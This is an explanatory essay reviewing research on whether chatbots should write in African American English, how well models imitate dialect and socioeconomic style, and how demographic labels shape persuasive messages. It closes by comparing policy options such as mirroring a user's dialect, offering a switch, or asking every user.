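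A reader may also want AAE from a chatbot in one situation but not in another. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in situations ranging from customer service to text messages. The options were always SAE, always AAE, automatic detection, a switch that the user controls, and no preference. SAE and the switch were the most popular choices overall. Participants favoured SAE for email and were more open to automatic detection in text messages.

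### How well models write it

A reader who dislikes a bad imitation might still welcome a good one. In 2023, the quality of the imitation depended heavily on the model. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) asked models to turn "Since Red is gone, my head is gone, and that's the only thing working" into AAE. The original AAE text had only dropped the verb "is". GPT-4 did the same, but ChatGPT added "ain't" twice and replaced "working" with "keepin' me going", which changes the meaning.

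Sandoval and colleagues got better results by giving three models two to five examples of real AAE and asking them to continue interviews and tweets. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated the continuations from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one.

| Statement and source | Human text | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
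| Contains AAE features (interviews) | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Sounds like mockery of AAE (interviews) | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Sounds like mockery of AAE (tweets) | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the transcripts of Black Americans' speech. But the models seemed to use noticeably more dialect than the people, and Llama 3's tweets came significantly closer to mockery than real ones. One Mixtral passage, which an annotator strongly agreed was mocking, spelled "to" as "tuh" and "was" as "wuz". Most Americans pronounce "was" that way in any dialect, so the respelling doesn't indicate the speaker's accent and mainly suggests that the speaker is uneducated.

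Models underuse AAE when they aren't asked to use it. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 extracts from interviews between Black Americans who knew each other well. For each extract, each model wrote the next turn 50 times from a short summary of what the speaker should say. A classifier then looked for five grammatical features of AAE, such as habitual "be". It found at least one in 5.0 to 7.5 percent of the models' turns and in 14 percent of the real speakers' turns. The 14 percent figure has a margin of error of about seven points because there were only 100 real turns.

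The version of Gemini that reasoned before answering recognised African American English grammar best but used it least. De Timmerman and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming problems pushes reasoning models toward standard language. The models tested were smaller ones from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Even in relaxed conversation, real AAE speakers used none of the five features in 86 percent of their turns. An assistant that puts dialect into every answer therefore imitates them poorly, even if each sentence is grammatical. One of Basoah's participants similarly complained that people who use slang "don't talk like that constantly". De Timmerman and colleagues cite work by Finch and others in which AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE the chatbots used.

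Telling a model to match the user's dialect may make matters worse. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, Fleisig and others found in 2024 that models given this instruction produced more stereotypes and understood the user less well. Even positive portrayals can sound false. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three older models underused AAE grammar and warns that models' general cheerfulness can make AAE speakers sound melodramatic.

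Similar problems arise with social class. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities of lower and higher status. They asked four models, including GPT-5, to continue each text from its first 25 words. They then compared the continuations with the original texts using 94 features, such as word length, pronouns and sentence structure.

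The models adapted only slightly. Asking them to keep the same style, tone and diction made little difference. Telling them the writer's status produced larger differences, but these were often exaggerated or in the wrong direction. For example, higher-status Reddit users wrote slightly longer words, and all four models exaggerated this difference. Higher-status users also wrote shorter posts, but Mistral and Qwen made the higher-status posts longer.

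The real differences were often small. One common readability formula puts the lower-status Reddit posts at a school grade level of 7.04 and the higher-status ones at 7.18. A model that ignored status would be almost right on this measure, while one that exaggerated the difference could easily do worse.

Bassignana and colleagues also conclude that models imitate higher-status style better. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from a further test of one model, Gemma, on Reddit posts. The researchers also inferred status from topics, taking poverty and frugality as signs of lower status and hobbies such as golf and sailing as signs of higher status. Some differences in wording may therefore come from the subject, and many people who discuss frugality are not poor.

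### Guessing who is reading

A model that could write every variety perfectly would still have to choose one. It could look for clues in how the user writes, but AAE speakers don't always provide them. In De Timmerman's interviews, 37 of the 100 extracts had none of the five grammatical features in five turns of conversation. The features are also not unique to AAE. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues, 2023) points out that other English dialects have habitual "be" and multiple negation, and that outsiders often borrow both.

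Names are another possible clue. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an early study by OpenAI, examined how ChatGPT's answers differed when only the user's name changed. ChatGPT could store a name from one conversation and use it in a later one. The study found statistical differences that a single user could not have detected from one reply. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone it is assessing, such as a job applicant.

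Lucy and colleagues asked 491 people in the United States whether software that suggests replies to messages should adapt to names, family roles, countries, dialect or informal style. They also showed people messages with two possible replies and asked which they would use. Respondents were more willing to have software adapt to style than to names. They were split on dialect, with similar shares saying software should "always" or "never" adapt to it.

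Some respondents thought adaptation made replies more natural or helped people avoid causing offence abroad. Others wanted "correct" English for everyone or doubted that software could adapt well. Many worried about false assumptions. When a message mentioned that the sender was from Afghanistan, one respondent rejected a suggestion to meet at a bar because the sender might not drink. Even accurate guesses could seem "creepy" if the software inferred them from indirect clues.

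AAE speakers were more likely than others to say that software should at least sometimes adapt to dialect, but there were only 14 of them. The 41 people who used informal features such as stretched-out words in their own writing were less likely than others to want software always to adapt to style. If that result holds up, people's own writing style is an unreliable guide to the style they want from software.

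The survey concerned replies that users would send as their own. Someone who wants help sounding like herself in a text to her sister may not want a chatbot to address her that way. Lucy and colleagues also quote a respondent who thought an outsider "speaking in dialect" might offend some people.

### What models do with a demographic label

Sometimes an advertiser or campaign tells a system whom to address, so it doesn't have to guess. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large to write short messages about energy and climate for men or women in four age groups. The main test had 440 messages from each model, and its prompts also specified a region and a theme, such as patriotism or health.

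To measure how forceful each message was, Islam devised the Persuasion Bias Index, which adds three parts:

agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)

certainty = (words of certainty − hedges) ÷ (words of certainty + hedges)

index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands

The index counts words such as "will" and "must" as certain, and words such as "might" and "can" as hedges. Two of Mistral's messages to women show how it works.

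| Part of the message | Agency | Certainty | Commands | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you" (aged 65 and over) | +1 | +1 | 3 | 2.3 |
| "Together, we can power our homes and careers" (aged 25–44) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1.8 |

GPT-4o's messages averaged 0.56 on the index for men and 0.33 for women, and Llama's averaged 0.12 and −0.01. Mistral's difference was not statistically significant. All three models used more certain language with men. Age differences in the index varied between models. In a smaller test, words of warmth were much more common in messages to people over 65.

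The second example in the table shows a weakness of the index, which counts "can" as doubt even though "We can" sounds like a rallying cry. Some of the gender gap could therefore come from messages that encourage women with words the index counts as doubt. Islam acknowledges measuring wording rather than persuasion, so it is unknown whether women found these messages weaker, warmer or more patronising than those addressed to men.

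Some of the targeting was obvious without an index. One message addressed "Southeast women aged 25–44", and another promised older men that clean energy would save them money for fishing trips. A retired man who fishes might like the second message, but one who doesn't may wonder what else the sender assumes about him. Telling a model the reader's group can lead it to stereotype that group, as can also happen when automated judges are told to answer as a member of a group.

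A woman who receives a hesitant message can't see the more confident one sent to her brother. In explaining the purpose of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that fairness requires people to be able to understand how and why AI treats them as it does. Hidden adaptation makes that treatment difficult to understand, even when each message is harmless.

### The case against a single standard

SAE has connotations too, even though these problems make one standard style look safer. Basoah's participants associated SAE with professionalism and intelligence, and 28 comments from Queer slang speakers called it bland. One AAE speaker said the SAE assistant sounded "normal and like an actual AI". Chatbots have mostly used SAE, so people may prefer it partly because it is familiar. If chatbots had used many varieties from the start, AAE might seem less out of place.

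That is a good reason not to treat current preferences as permanent, but a weaker reason to override them now. If a company tried to raise the prestige of AAE by giving its speakers an AAE assistant that most of them didn't want, it would be using them to correct a ranking they didn't create.

A single standard can also exclude people. Lucy and colleagues found that deployed reply software sometimes offered no suggestions when a message contained a casual spelling such as "freeeezing". Sandoval and colleagues cite research on AAE speakers who change how they talk so software will understand them, which many find frustrating and alienating. They also cite a 2020 test in which commercial speech recognition had error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for White speakers.

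However, these are mostly failures to understand people, and a model can understand AAE without writing it. The argument from exclusion therefore gives developers a strong reason to make sure users get equally good answers whichever variety they write in, but less reason to have the model answer in AAE.

The remaining concern is that if nearly everything AI writes for its more than a billion users is in SAE, other varieties may come to seem even less suitable for serious subjects. Nobody has shown how large this effect is. Bad imitations of AAE could also lower its standing, so having AI write more AAE would help only if it wrote it well.

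### One default, mirroring, a switch or a question

A rough calculation shows how the main options compare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users speak AAE, and only 30 of them, and no other users, want answers in it. The system recognises 90 percent of AAE speakers, whatever their preference, and mistakes 5 percent of other users for AAE speakers. If there is a switch, half of those who want AAE find and use it. Basoah's results suggest the 30 percent share for a quiz, and the other numbers are invented.

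| Policy | Want AAE and get it | Want AAE but get SAE | Get AAE without wanting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE for everyone | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Mirror the user's dialect | 27 | 3 | 108 |
| Mirror it with perfect recognition | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Offer a switch | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask every user | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Better recognition reduces the number of unwanted AAE answers but still leaves 70, because people don't always want to read what they speak. Mirroring would look better where most AAE speakers wanted it, perhaps in casual text messages. The errors may also differ in seriousness. A user who wanted AAE and got SAE misses some warmth, while a user who unexpectedly got AAE might be amused, puzzled or insulted.

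De Timmerman and colleagues object to making people ask for their own variety, because people whom the technology already disadvantages would then have to work for equal treatment. They would prefer models that are better trained to respond to context without being asked. But if a model gets the context wrong, the person who has to tell it to stop will often be an AAE speaker too. Their objection is strongest against a switch hidden in a settings menu.

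Asking every user the same question spreads the work of choosing a style more evenly. Asking only people whom the system suspects of speaking AAE would reveal that guess, which could offend them as much as an answer in dialect. The question could be about tone, with choices such as formal, casual or "the way I write", so that people wouldn't have to state their race or name their dialect. Users would also need an easy way to change their answer, since many want different styles for different tasks. A user who chooses AAE has consented to it but may still get a caricature.

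Developers can also match a message's formality without copying its dialect. In Lucy's study, people judged informal replies unusable in 28.6 percent of cases when the original message was less casual, but in 9.5 percent when it was more casual. Answering a short, relaxed message in the same style requires few assumptions about who wrote it.

Published rules for chatbots allow this kind of adaptation. According to *OpenAI Model Spec evolves into comprehensive framework for AI behavior*, a third-party summary, the default tone and style can change without an explicit request, but departures from principles such as truthfulness require one. A casual message is reasonable evidence that its writer would accept a casual answer, but a message in AAE is much weaker evidence that its writer wants an answer in AAE. Developers who let chatbots change style without an explicit request therefore have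 good reason to treat the two cases differently.
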